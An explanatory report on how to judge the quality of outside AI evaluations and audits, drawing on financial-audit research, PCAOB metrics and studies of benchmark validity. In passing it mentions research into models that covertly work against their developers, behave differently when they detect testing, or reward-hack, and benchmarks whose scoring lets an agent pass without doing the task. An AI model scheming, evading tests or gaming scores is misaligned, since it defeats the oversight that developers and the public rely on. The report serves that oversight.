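# Measuring the quality of third-party AI evaluations and audits

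## What outside evaluators of AI do, and why their work is hard to judge

Third-party evaluation of AI is the testing and checking of AI models, and of the companies that build them, by people who do not work for those companies. It developed around the large general-purpose models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These developers test their own models too, but they have a financial interest in the results, so governments, customers and sometimes the developers themselves want an outside assessment. The evaluators nearly always deliver a report. Its readers can see the conclusion but usually have little evidence of how thorough the evaluation was.

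### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or place it in a simulated office and see whether it deceives the people it works for. An audit checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. To audit a developer's claim that it monitors everything its models do inside the company, an auditor would read the monitoring policy, check logs and talk to the engineers. The audit might also include an evaluation, such as an attempt to get bad behaviour past the monitor.

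In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes nearly the same distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. Tests for dangerous capabilities generate facts, while the non-profit METR analysed evidence produced by others when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills differ and most of the facts in a full risk assessment will come from the developer anyway. Likewise, the people who test a company's network by trying to break in need not work with the people who assess its overall risk.

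The word "audit" implies less in AI than in older industries, so a reader who learns only that a developer "passed an audit" has learned very little. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes what aerospace requires of an audit of how an aircraft's systems fit together. The auditors must come from outside, follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and test at the level of the requirement, so that a requirement on the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. The paper also reviews 58 documents on comparable audits of AI systems, nearly two thirds of which conceptualised or proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. It cites earlier research which found that work labelled as an AI audit often lacks independent oversight.

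### Who does the work

METR is a good example of the non-profit testers. It specialises in measuring what AI systems can do when they act on their own over long tasks, and in 2026 it investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that METR says it takes no money from the leading developers, though critics point to personal ties between its staff and the companies. (Who pays the evaluator matters a good deal in other trades as well.)

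Governments have their own institutes for testing AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine new models before release for risks such as misuse and cyberattack, according to *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute does similar testing.

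Commercial assurance firms bring a different background to evaluating AI. Schellman, for example, became known for assessing companies' cybersecurity and now sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Avani Desai, acknowledges that neither a technical nor an assurance background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. She says technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and supporting evidence. Some new products try to combine the two. Desai describes one from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It pairs a standard examination of a firm's data controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

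### From contract to report

An engagement starts with a contract that fixes its scope, meaning which models and questions it covers and how long it lasts. Scope can vary widely even with a single client. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, whose staff would work with the company's internal systems. All four arrangements are called embedded assessments. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its people will study four questions: whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The non-profit lab Transluce agreed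 to six weeks. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked), which is close to a pure audit of evaluations. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks a lot like contract work.

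Evaluators' access, meaning what they may see and use, ranges from the public interface that any customer can use to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and the company's internal records. Until recently most outsiders saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too little. Developers use their models internally for long periods before releasing them, and much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face incident, which arose early in development, so a check of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo sells the remedy it recommends,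 but its point about timing is valid regardless.

The November agreements go somewhat beyond earlier practice. For instance, they let METR sample intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz welcomes this but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. By early December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) had reported researchers' concern that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Some proposals, including a scale of AI Assurance Levels, would grade audits on such differences in access.

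The results of the testing itself depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools, more computing power or further training. When a model fails a task, either it cannot do the task or the evaluator did not manage to get it to. An afternoon of testing with default settings will rarely show which. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations omit critical components, such as measuring how much a model's answers vary from prompt to prompt.

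The developer normally sees a draft before publication. This is reasonable, since a report on a model's weaknesses can contain trade secrets or instructions for an attacker, but it also lets the developer press for softer wording. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are meant to deal with this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain publicly how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, and it may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Readers should at least be able to see where information is missing from the finished report, but other evaluators don't have to negotiate for the same rights.

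### The White House accord

Much more of this work is now on order. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), is the president's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the two-page text. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have:

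- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and makes sure somebody fixes the problems they find.

None of this is law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

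Dates were then set in December for Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (listed as xAI among the September signatories). Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first meeting of its board committee. The external auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company can meet the December requirement to hire one by signing a contract.

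On Desai's reading, the accord also does not define who may do the auditing, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". OpenAI has already presented its November agreements as part of its compliance. Going by Desai's account of the wording, a review by a commercial firm that spent two weeks reading policy documents might count equally. In an opinion article for Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at A-LIGN, another assurance firm, argues that without rules, auditors who do the work properly lose business to those who do not. Schellman and A-LIGN would both gain from a rule that only qualified firms may audit, so their support for one should be discounted somewhat. Their description of the gap does not depend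 on their motives, however, and Mascellino's summary also mentions no qualifications.

### Two clean reports

A weak evaluation and a thorough one can reach the same conclusion. Suppose two developers each hire an evaluator to find out whether their new model would help an amateur attack a water treatment plant. The first model would help if the amateur broke the request into innocent-looking steps, but its evaluator spends three days asking directly through the public interface and collects refusals. The second model would not help, whatever anyone tried. Its evaluator spends two months with full access, retrains a copy to remove the refusals and hires a water engineer to judge the answers. Both evaluators report, in the same words, that they found no evidence of meaningful help.

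Suppose, as a made-up example, that one model in five has a dangerous flaw. A careful evaluator finds the flaw in 90% of the models that have it, and a careless one finds it in 20%. Both report everything they find, and neither raises false alarms. A clean report from the careful evaluator lowers the chance that a model has the flaw from 20% to about 2%, while one from the careless evaluator lowers it only to about 17%. Yet if each evaluates a hundred models, the careless evaluator will issue about 96 clean reports and the careful one about 82. To anyone who sees only these totals, the careless evaluator appears to have safer clients, and a developer who mainly wants a clean report has a reason to hire the careless one.

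Buyers cannot reliably learn from experience whether an evaluation was good. The buyer of a bad evaluation finds out only if someone exploits the flaw it missed, investigators trace the harm back to the model, and somebody asks why the evaluator missed the flaw. Developers replace their models within months, so the flawed one may be gone before any of that happens. Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it.

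Reading an evaluation report closely is of limited help in judging its quality. Some reports rest on facts that they do not disclose, because the developer shared them in confidence. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. The evaluator draws a public conclusion from private evidence, and readers must trust the evaluator. This lets outsiders examine things that no company would publish, but it also leaves sceptical readers without the material they would need to check the work. Critical reports are also ambiguous, since a long list of faults can reflect either a bad developer or a thorough evaluator.

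### The trade with the longest record

Accountants have had this problem for much longer. A US company whose shares trade on a stock exchange must publish accounts every year and have an outside accounting firm audit them. The auditor tests the company's controls, examines a sample of its transactions and issues an audit opinion, a short formal statement on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules. The opinion covers only material errors, those large enough to matter to an investor, and offers "reasonable assurance", which is well short of a guarantee. An auditor who finds serious problems can qualify the opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. The great majority of opinions on large companies are clean and use almost identical wording, so an investor comparing two of them is in much the same position as the reader of the two reports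 on the water plant.

Finance has some ways of finding out afterwards whether an audit missed something. One is the restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. If an auditor had approved the original accounts, a restatement is a sign that the audit missed something.

Another way to check auditors' work is to inspect it. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after years of false accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. The telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, followed in 2002. Until then US accounting firms had largely policed each other by reviewing one another's work. For the auditors of public companies, Congress replaced that system with a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes the standards they must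 follow and can fine or bar those that break them. It also inspects firms with more than 100 public companies as clients every year, and smaller firms that audit public companies at least every three years. The inspectors choose some finished audits and check the working papers to see whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence to justify its opinion.

Researchers have more than two decades of data from restatements and inspections on which financial audits went wrong, and can compare it with what each audit cost and who carried it out. AI evaluation has nothing comparable yet. Under the White House accord, only a committee of the developer's own board oversees the outside evaluator.

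## What "quality" means for an audit

Measuring audit quality requires defining it first, and accountants have never agreed on a definition. Three are in common use. People using different definitions would mostly agree about terrible audits but differ about ordinary ones, and each definition would lead to a different way of judging AI evaluators.

### Detection times reporting

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is the product of two numbers:

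audit quality = detection rate × reporting rate

The detection rate is the share of existing flaws that the auditor finds, and the reporting rate is the share of found flaws that the auditor discloses. An AI evaluator who finds 80% of serious flaws and reports half of those has an audit quality of 40%, and so does one who finds half and reports 80% of those. But poor detection calls for better tests, more time or more access, while poor reporting calls for a contract that protects the right to publish.

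The multiplication is exact because the reporting rate counts only flaws the auditor has already found. But both rates must refer to the same kind of flaw. An auditor might report nearly every minor flaw but few of the worst ones, because developers have the most reason to resist those findings.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote DeAngelo's full definition, which begins with the "market assessed joint probability". Strictly, the definition describes what investors believe about an auditor. An AI developer's customers need the actual probability, which could be very different from what they believe because they have few past failures to learn from.

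Simunic and Stein also doubt that the reporting rate varies much between accounting firms. An auditor who hides a known material error commits fraud and risks prison and the loss of a licence, so they expect firms to differ mainly in detection. This argument is weaker for AI, where an evaluator whose contract requires silence can withhold a finding without committing fraud. Both the detection rate and the reporting rate therefore need measuring in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers "can substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that draw on non-public information. Several of these authors work for evaluators and have seen such contracts first-hand.

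### Assurance and compliance

*A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) defines higher audit quality as "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". Under this definition, quality depends on how far a reader can trust the final accounts. An auditor therefore gets credit for persuading a client to fix its books before publication, even though no breach remains to report. The AI equivalent would be greater assurance that a model is safe, and it would likewise credit an evaluator whose early findings led the developer to retrain the model.

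Audit quality is hard to isolate because the result depends on the client as well as the auditor. DeFond and Zhang call audit quality "inextricably intertwined" with the quality of the reporting, which varies with the company and its accounting systems. The accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia tested how well the usual public measures of audit quality predict the faults that US inspectors find in individual audits. They predicted poorly even when combined, perhaps because most of them mix the quality of the accounts with the quality of the audit. *Issues Raised by Studying DeFond and Zhang* (Donovan, Frankel and colleagues, 2014), a reply to DeFond and Zhang, proposes that the definition include the institutional features of the audit process and the advantages that one auditor has over another.

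Practising auditors tend to define quality as compliance with auditing standards. In 2012, Christensen, Glover and colleagues asked 93 auditors from six large firms and 102 private investors with business degrees to define audit quality in their own words (*Understanding Audit Quality*, 2016). They sorted the 197 answers into categories. The table shows the most common categories as a share of each group's answers.

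| Definition of audit quality | Auditors | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with auditing standards | 26% | 7% |
| Accurate, reliable financial statements | 18% | 7% |
| A well-planned audit | 11% | 13% |
| Well-trained, competent auditors | 10% | 30% |
| Independent, sceptical auditors | 4% | 10% |

The figures are only a rough guide, because about one in twenty of the investors approached responded and an industry body, the Center for Audit Quality, funded the work. The pattern still makes sense, since auditors name things that they control or are judged by, and investors name what they would look for when hiring someone. Neither group's common answers include the chance of catching an error. One audit partner told the researchers that compliance was "the minimum requirement" and that better staff could raise quality above it.

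Defining quality as compliance has the advantage that a reviewer can check it from the files. But an auditor can follow every standard and still miss a material error. Simunic and Stein explain that the auditor would normally have a good defence in court in that case. A more basic problem for AI is that evaluators have few agreed standards to comply with.

The choice of definition matters less when an audit is very bad. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) collects allegations against auditors from 141 Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement cases and 153 investor lawsuits. The lawyers typically claimed that the auditor had missed or concealed a breach, that the accounts were bad as a result, and that the auditor had violated the standards. The most common allegation, made in 200 cases, was that the auditor had failed to gather enough competent evidence.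 Nearly all the lawsuits were settled before a court decided whether the claims were true.

DeAngelo's definition is the most useful of the three for comparing AI evaluators. It describes the evaluator rather than the client, and anyone who knows where the flaws are can test an evaluator against it.

### A worked example

Suppose the careful and careless evaluators compared earlier no longer report everything they find. One model in ten has a serious flaw, and neither evaluator reports flaws that don't exist. Evaluator A finds 90% of the flaws and reports 95% of what it finds, so its audit quality is 85.5%. Evaluator B finds 50% and reports 80%, which gives 40%.

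Suppose A and B each examine 2,000 models, of which 200 are flawed, so a model has a 10% chance of being flawed before any evaluation. A finds 180 of the flaws and reports 171, so 29 flawed models receive clean reports along with the 1,800 sound ones. A model with a clean report from A therefore has a 29 in 1,829 chance of being flawed, or 1.6%. B finds 100 flaws and reports 80, which leaves 120 flawed models among 1,920 clean reports, or 6.25%. A clean report from A removes most of the original risk, while one from B removes little more than a third.

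A knew about 9 of its remaining 29 flawed models and did not report them. If A reported everything it found, the chance of a flaw after a clean report would fall from 1.6% to 1.1%. The same change would lower B's figure from 6.25% to 5.3%, so B's main problem is failing to detect flaws.

Real evaluators also raise false alarms. A test may count an attack as successful when it did nothing, or a grader may misread a harmless answer as a dangerous one. Suppose both evaluators report a serious flaw in 10% of the sound models. Their clean reports remain almost as informative, since the chance of a flaw after one rises only to 1.8% for A and 6.9% for B. Their warnings, which were always correct before, become much less reliable. A now issues 171 correct warnings and 180 mistaken ones, so a model that A warns about has only a 49% chance of being flawed. For B the figure is 31%. A developer who has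 seen half of an evaluator's warnings turn out to be wrong has a reason to ignore the next one.

The general formula for the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of models that are flawed, q is the audit quality and f is the share of sound models that draw a false alarm. Simunic and Stein use a version of this for financial audits with f set to zero. They reason that an auditor who sees signs of a material error will keep sampling, and will eventually discover if the signs were misleading. An AI evaluator can sometimes do the same, for example by rerunning a suspicious result. More runs will not help if the test itself is wrong, however, and a short engagement may end before anyone has resolved the doubt.

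DeAngelo's definition also leaves out false alarms. An evaluator who reported a serious flaw in every model, without testing any, would catch and report every real flaw and so score 100%. Any published figure for audit quality therefore needs a false-alarm rate beside it.

### Safe models and accurate reports

An evaluator's quality is separate from the safety of its clients' models, though people often judge one by the other. Suppose a cautious developer produces a serious flaw in only one model in fifty, and hires the weak evaluator B. Assuming no false alarms, a clean report from B leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw, which is lower than the 1.6% that a clean report from A leaves for an average model. B's figure is lower because its client's models are safer, not because its work has improved.

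Simunic and Stein distinguish the credibility of the auditor, meaning its tests' power to detect an error, from the credibility of the accounts after the audit. In their hypothetical cases, an auditor who would catch 90% of errors leaves a 2% chance of an undetected error if the chance before the audit was 20%, and a 9% chance if it was 50%. A hospital deciding whether to use a model cares about the final probability, while a regulator deciding which evaluators to trust needs the detection rate. The regulator can't work out that rate from clients' safety records without knowing how risky the clients were before the audit.

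The accuracy of an evaluator's reports is an even worse guide when flaws are rare. In the example, an evaluator who passes every model without examining it is right nine times in ten. The table compares this evaluator with A and B.

| | A | B | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models reported, out of 200 | 171 | 80 | 0 |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | 1.6% | 6.25% | 10% |
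| Share of all reports that are correct | 98.6% | 94% | 90% |
| The same, if A and B raise false alarms on 10% of sound models | 89.6% | 85% | 90% |

Once A raises false alarms, it is right slightly less often than an evaluator who approves everything without checking. Ranking evaluators by accuracy would therefore put that evaluator first, even though A still catches and reports 171 of the 200 flaws.

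This matters because clients choose auditors partly on accuracy. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, studied members of audit committees, the board members who deal with a company's auditor. In choosing an auditor, they gave the most weight, about equally, to the accuracy of the opinion and the auditor's communication with management and the committee. Of 20 members interviewed, 19 thought audit quality in the market was strong. They may be right, but as long as most companies' accounts are free of serious errors, they would have much the same experience with a mediocre auditor.

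### Tests that measure something else

An evaluator can run a test correctly, report the result honestly and still miss a flaw because the test measures something else. Psychologists say that such a test lacks construct validity, meaning that its score is not good evidence about the thing it claims to measure. The validity of the tests limits the quality of the audit as a whole. If A's tests covered only half of the important flaws, its detection rate would fall from 90% to 45%. A clean report from A would then leave a 6% chance of a flaw, nearly as high as after a clean report from B.

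Many AI evaluations rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. They found that:

- 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested;
- 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity;
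- 32.4% included a comparison with human performance;
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

When two reviewers examined the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. Benchmarks for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, often tried to measure contested concepts such as "harmlessness". An evaluator who reports that a model scored well on harmlessness tells the reader little unless they also explain what counted as harmless.

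AI agents carry out long tasks using tools, and tests of them can go wrong in further ways. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper combines these conditions with a third part on reporting to form the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

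Some of the errors were large. One benchmark, τ-bench, includes customers who ask for impossible things, such as a change to a non-refundable airline ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse. But the scoring also accepted an empty reply, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the programming jobs.

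An error that inflates scores can hide a flaw or suggest one that isn't there, depending on what the test measures. Zhu and colleagues also applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities, and cut its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. An evaluator using the uncorrected version to look for dangerous hacking ability could have raised a false alarm. On a test of safe behaviour, the same kind of error would make a dangerous model look safe.

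Some researchers now report their own tests against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning methods, keeps the final test data away from the agent and has a separate agent calculate the scores. The paper also acknowledges that it lacks a comparison with human researchers. This disclosure is useful, but the people who built the test also filled in the checklist.

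A checklist can find broken scoring, but a test whose scoring works may still measure the wrong concept. Meera Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure bias, for example, should rank the models in a similar order. The rankings did agree among benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. But they were often only weakly related, unrelated or reversed among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content.

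The clearest case was the accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and the BBQ rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Commercial developers often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

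Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement does not prove bad construction, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary separately. That is fair, but it doesn't much help the reader of an evaluation. If the parts vary separately, two competent evaluators can test the same model for "bias", reach opposite conclusions and both be right about what they measured.

### What counts as a breach

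The arithmetic above assumes that someone can say which models are flawed. Accountants have detailed rules about what a company's accounts must contain, and only material errors count. AI has no agreed equivalent, so it is unclear what an evaluator would have to miss for the evaluation to have failed.

One answer is to hold developers to their own claims. If a company says it monitors its models and the logs show that it doesn't, an evaluator can report a breach without any agreement on what makes a model safe. Checking such claims is half of Brundage and colleagues' definition of an AI audit. The drawback is that a developer can reduce its risk of a breach by claiming little. An evaluator who found every false claim would still have no breach to report for a dangerous model that its developer had described honestly.

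The other half of their definition is a check of the developer's systems and practices against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A company's policies have the same weakness as its claims, because the company writes them, and so will the minimum internal standards due under the White House accord. Regulations come from outside the company but may not cover a new risk. An evaluator could use best practice to criticise a weak policy, but honest evaluators may disagree about what best practice is. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need "a meaningful set of safety and security standards" to check companies against, and one of their main worries is that auditing could turn into box-ticking.

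A third approach defines the breach as a particular result, whatever the developer promised. For the water treatment plant, the evaluator might call the model flawed if amateurs who use it get measurably further in planning an attack than amateurs with only a search engine. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmarks have a precise working definition that also lists what it leaves out. Of the three approaches, defining a result comes closest to what the public cares about. It also takes the most work, and an evaluator who writes a new definition for each engagement will produce results that are hard to compare with anyone else's.

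Accounting has a milder version of the same problem. Simunic and Stein note that the criteria for an error or materiality can be ambiguous, and suggest treating good judgement in such cases as part of the power of an auditor's tests. That works in finance because a court or regulator can later decide which judgement was correct, but nobody yet has that role for AI evaluations in general.

Leaving the definition open would also let evaluators inflate their own reporting rates. Suppose an evaluator finds ten problems and publishes six. If all ten count as serious, its reporting rate is 60%, but it can raise the rate to 100% by deciding afterwards that the four unpublished problems were minor. An experimenter who plants a flaw in a model avoids this problem by choosing the flaw in advance. For ordinary evaluations, the contract would have to state what counts as a serious flaw before testing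 begins, and neither the evaluator nor the developer should be free to change that definition once the results are in.

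## Hours, staff and fees as indicators of audit quality

Nobody can observe the detection rate of an auditor's ordinary work, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in the accounts. Accountants have therefore looked for observable quantities that might indicate audit quality. The easiest to collect are input indicators, which describe what went into an audit, such as the hours it took, the experience of the people who did it and the fee the client paid. AI evaluators could publish similar figures about their own work almost immediately, and accountants have studied for years how well such figures indicate quality.

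### The 28 indicators of 2015

In 2008 a committee advising the US Treasury recommended that the PCAOB find out whether accounting firms could publish indicators of audit quality. The committee hoped that companies would use the indicators to choose auditors more carefully, and that smaller firms could then compete with larger ones. The PCAOB put the project off until 2012 and then reviewed about 70 possible indicators. Its *Concept Release on Audit Quality Indicators* (2015) asked for comments on 28 of them.

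| Group | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Audit professionals (12) | Ratio of senior to junior staff; partners' workload; managers' and staff workload; technical resources; use of specialists; experience; industry expertise; staff turnover; work sent to service centres; training hours; hours spent on risky areas; hours spent in each phase of the audit |
| Audit process (8) | Surveys of the firm's staff; quality ratings and pay; fees, effort and client risk; compliance with independence rules; investment in infrastructure; internal quality reviews; PCAOB inspection results; tests of technical competence |
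| Audit results (8) | Restatements; fraud and other misconduct in reporting; quality of clients' accounts; timely warnings of weak internal controls; timely warnings that a client may not survive; surveys of audit committees; enforcement cases; private lawsuits |

Nearly all the indicators about audit professionals are input indicators, as are fees and investment in infrastructure. Experienced auditors on the PCAOB's staff selected the indicators, considering how closely each was likely to track audit quality, whether firms had the data, and whether firms would start managing their work to improve the number. The PCAOB acknowledged that the choices were still partly intuitive, and it hoped to collect enough data to find out which indicators worked.

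It also said that the indicators were "not formulas" and would be most useful for prompting questions. For example, an audit committee might learn that its auditor planned to use few partners and many junior staff, and would then want to know how this compared with audits of similar companies, and why. Two audits with the same figures could still differ in quality. Professional scepticism, an auditor's readiness to doubt what the client says, matters a great deal, but no number measures it directly.

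### Eight metrics and a change of name

The PCAOB returned to the subject in April 2024 with a proposal covering 11 areas. On 21 November it adopted eight, which the PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) describes:

- **Partner and manager involvement:** the hours of senior people relative to those of junior staff.
- **Workload:** the average weekly hours of senior people, across everything they work on.
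- **Training:** average hours a year.
- **Experience:** senior people's years at an accounting firm.
- **Industry experience:** their years of work in the client's industry.
- **Retention:** how many senior people stayed.
- **Allocation of hours:** the share of the work done before and after the end of the client's financial year.
- **Restatement history:** corrections over three years to accounts and reports on internal controls that the firm had audited.

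Seven of the eight are input indicators. Every firm that audited at least one larger listed company would have had to publish all eight. Firms would have reported most of them for each audit of such a company as well as for the whole firm, because investors had said that figures for individual audits would be the most useful. They would have reported retention and restatements only for the whole firm. They could have added up to 1,000 characters of explanation.

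The final rule left out four areas from the April proposal:

- the use of specialists and shared service centres;
- the hours spent on risky areas of the audit;
- the relation between quality ratings and pay;
- the results of firms' own internal monitoring.

The PCAOB said its changes addressed concerns that some of the data was hard to collect, sensitive or ambiguous. The most serious cut was probably the hours spent on risky areas, which could have shown whether auditors put their effort where errors were most likely. The final list also did not include the total hours an audit took. In January 2023, members of the PCAOB's investor advisory group had asked for eight indicators as a minimum. The rule covered their requests about staffing and most of those about workload, but not their request for a measure combining fees, effort and client risk.

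The PCAOB had by then renamed the figures from "audit quality indicators" to "firm and engagement metrics", because it did not want to imply that any set of numbers could measure audit quality completely. Some commenters took the new name as a sign that the regulator no longer cared about quality. The PCAOB replied that it had changed the name only for clarity. Years of experience and weekly hours are only partial proxies for care and scepticism. The PCAOB expected readers to use the metrics mainly to see whether an audit looked typical or unusual.

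### The dispute over publication

Accounting firms had argued since 2015 that no standard set of numbers would help anyone understand audit quality. They wanted to keep reporting voluntary or to discuss the figures privately with each client's audit committee. Grant Thornton, one of the larger firms, made the same argument about the 2024 rule in a letter quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics*. The firm wrote that audit committees know what is unusual about their own company and can ask the auditor follow-up questions. Other critics predicted that the metrics would become a box-ticking exercise or overload readers with information.

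Audits are meant to protect investors, but investors do not attend those private discussions. Their representatives wanted the figures published so that firms would compete on quality and shareholders would have some information when they voted on the choice of auditor. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, observed that auditors dislike being treated as a commodity that clients buy on price, and argued that they therefore need to give investors some way to value their work. One commenter on the 2015 proposals objected to any competition on quality, because every audit ought to be good. But the PCAOB had already found in its inspections that audit quality varied, with some teams doing excellent work and others falling well short.

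Voluntary reporting had given investors little to compare. In 2022 the PCAOB's staff reviewed three years of reports from the 20 largest firms and found that nine firms published firm-wide metrics. These firms chose different metrics, calculated them differently, and generally published nothing about individual audits. The PCAOB also doubted that the public would ignore the new data. Critics had made the same prediction when it required firms to name the partner in charge of each audit, but people ran more than 333,000 searches on its database of audit participants in 2023. The searches are good evidence of interest, but they don't show that anyone chose a better auditor as a result.

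The rule needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Donald Trump had won the presidential election shortly before the PCAOB adopted it. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) records that the PCAOB filed the rule on 22 November 2024 and withdrew it on 11 February 2025, a month before the SEC's deadline for a decision. In a statement reported by the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA called the decision to withdraw "the right one". The AICPA had feared that small and midsized firms would stop auditing public companies rather than comply. No firm ever had to publish the metrics, so the episode did not show whether investors would have learned anything from them.

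In June 2026 the PCAOB asked the public whether to revisit the metrics (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). The accounting industry's Center for Audit Quality (2026) advised against it and repeated that such figures may have limited value outside discussions with audit committees. By 1 October the PCAOB had announced work on the metrics, but only as a research project (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input*). Its staff will ask audit committees and investors which metrics, "if any", they would find useful (PCAOB, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*). Britain's Financial Reporting Council has already published metrics on audit firms, alongside its 2026 review of audit quality, according to an August 2026 update from the Center for Audit Quality.

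### What a high figure could mean

The firms had an obvious interest in keeping the figures private, but their point about context is a serious one. The argument against judging an audit by its inputs has four premises:

1. More work, done competently, catches more errors.
2. Auditors do more work where they expect more errors, and charge more where they fear a lawsuit.
3. Some firms need more hours than others to do the same work.
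4. An outsider sees the hours or the fee, but not how risky the auditor thought the client was or how efficiently the team worked.

A large number of hours could mean a thorough audit, a difficult client or an inefficient firm, and an outsider cannot tell which. The made-up audits below show how misleading hours can be. In these examples, the auditors report every error they find, so the chance that an error remains undetected is the chance of an error times the share of errors the auditor misses.

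| Audit | Hours | Chance of a material error | Share of errors caught | Chance of an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
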